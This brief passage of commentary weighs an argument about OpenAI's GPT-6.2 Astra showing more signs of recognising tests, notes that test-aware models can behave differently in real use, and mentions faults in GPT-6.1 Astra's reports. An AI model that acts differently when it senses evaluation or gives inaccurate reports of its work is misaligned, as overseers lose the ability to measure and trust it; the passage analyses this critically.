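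His argument is somewhat persuasive, since GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests. But OpenAI found that some test-aware models behave better in real use, so tests could make a model look either better or worse than it is. It would be more useful to know how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra's reports were than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Press coverage of the September decision doesn't give scores or OpenAI's threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed the fault or accepted a milder version of it.
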